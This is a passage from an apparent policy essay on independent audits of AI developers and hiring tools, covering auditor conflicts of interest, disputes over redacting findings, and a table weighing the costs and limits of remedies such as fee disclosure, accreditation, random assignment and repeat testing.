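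Auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit are a separate problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so it could easily survive without Anthropic, but its consultants who sell Claude projects might not welcome a damning report by their colleagues.

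The most heated argument is about redaction. Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluators have the right to publish the rest. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question.

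Some redaction is unavoidable. If METR found a phrase that gets bioweapon instructions past Anthropic's filters, publishing it would be reckless. But the most damaging findings are often sensitive too. If evaluators reported that a filter misses 30% of attacks in a certain form, Anthropic could fairly redact the description of that form, and might argue for redacting the 30% figure as well because it would encourage attackers. Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings is right, but a reader who sees only the redacted report can't tell whether the company followed it.

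Someone outside the company could read the full and redacted versions and certify that the cuts leave the conclusions intact. California's SB 813 takes a modest step in this direction for the yearly reports that verification organisations file about themselves. The organisations must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years.

### What each remedy would cost

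The remedies differ greatly in price, and none deals with every failure. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the auditor's fee, other contracts with the client, and any dismissal | Hidden ties; quiet replacement of a critic | Almost nothing | Ties that everyone knows about and tolerates |
| A year's wait before joining the client | Leniency in the hope of a job | Little money, but some experts would avoid audit work | Friendship |
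| Accreditation | Incompetent firms | Tens of thousands of dollars a year per firm | Competent firms that want to please |
| Public inspection of working papers | Careless or unsupported conclusions | Several million dollars a year for a small inspectorate | Faults that never reached the papers |
| Random assignment and central payment | Leniency to keep a client | A small office, besides the audit fees | Auditors who lack the skill |
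| Repeat tests by a second team | False or careless results | Perhaps a fifth of the audit fee | Whatever both teams miss |
| Legal right of access, with a neutral reader for redactions | Eviction; buried findings | A law, and a few people with security clearance | Evaluators who soften their own reports |
| A list of who must be audited | Companies that never hire an auditor | Low for frontier developers, high for employers | Poor audits |

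US securities rules offer a model for the first row. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Putting the same requirements in a contract with METR would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to end METR's access after a dispute, and would need no new law.

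For hiring tools, a city could copy most of the Gujarat design. The five-person audit described earlier took 41 working days. At $1,000 a day, it would cost $41,000, and repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $8,000. A vendor with 200 customers could recover the total by charging each about $250. The city would also need to find the vendors, perhaps by asking large employers which tools they license.

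Auditing six frontier developers at $1.5 million per audit, with the same share of repeat tests, would cost about $11 million a year. This money shouldn't be hard to collect, since Illinois can already divide the cost of running its act among the large developers, according to Levi and colleagues. Legislators could extend that levy to cover the audits.

With so few qualified firms, though, drawing one at random every year would be wasteful. The state could instead appoint each auditor for a non-renewable three-year term and bar the developer from dismissing it. The auditor would then have no need to please the developer to keep the job, but every three years a new team would have to spend months learning how the company works.
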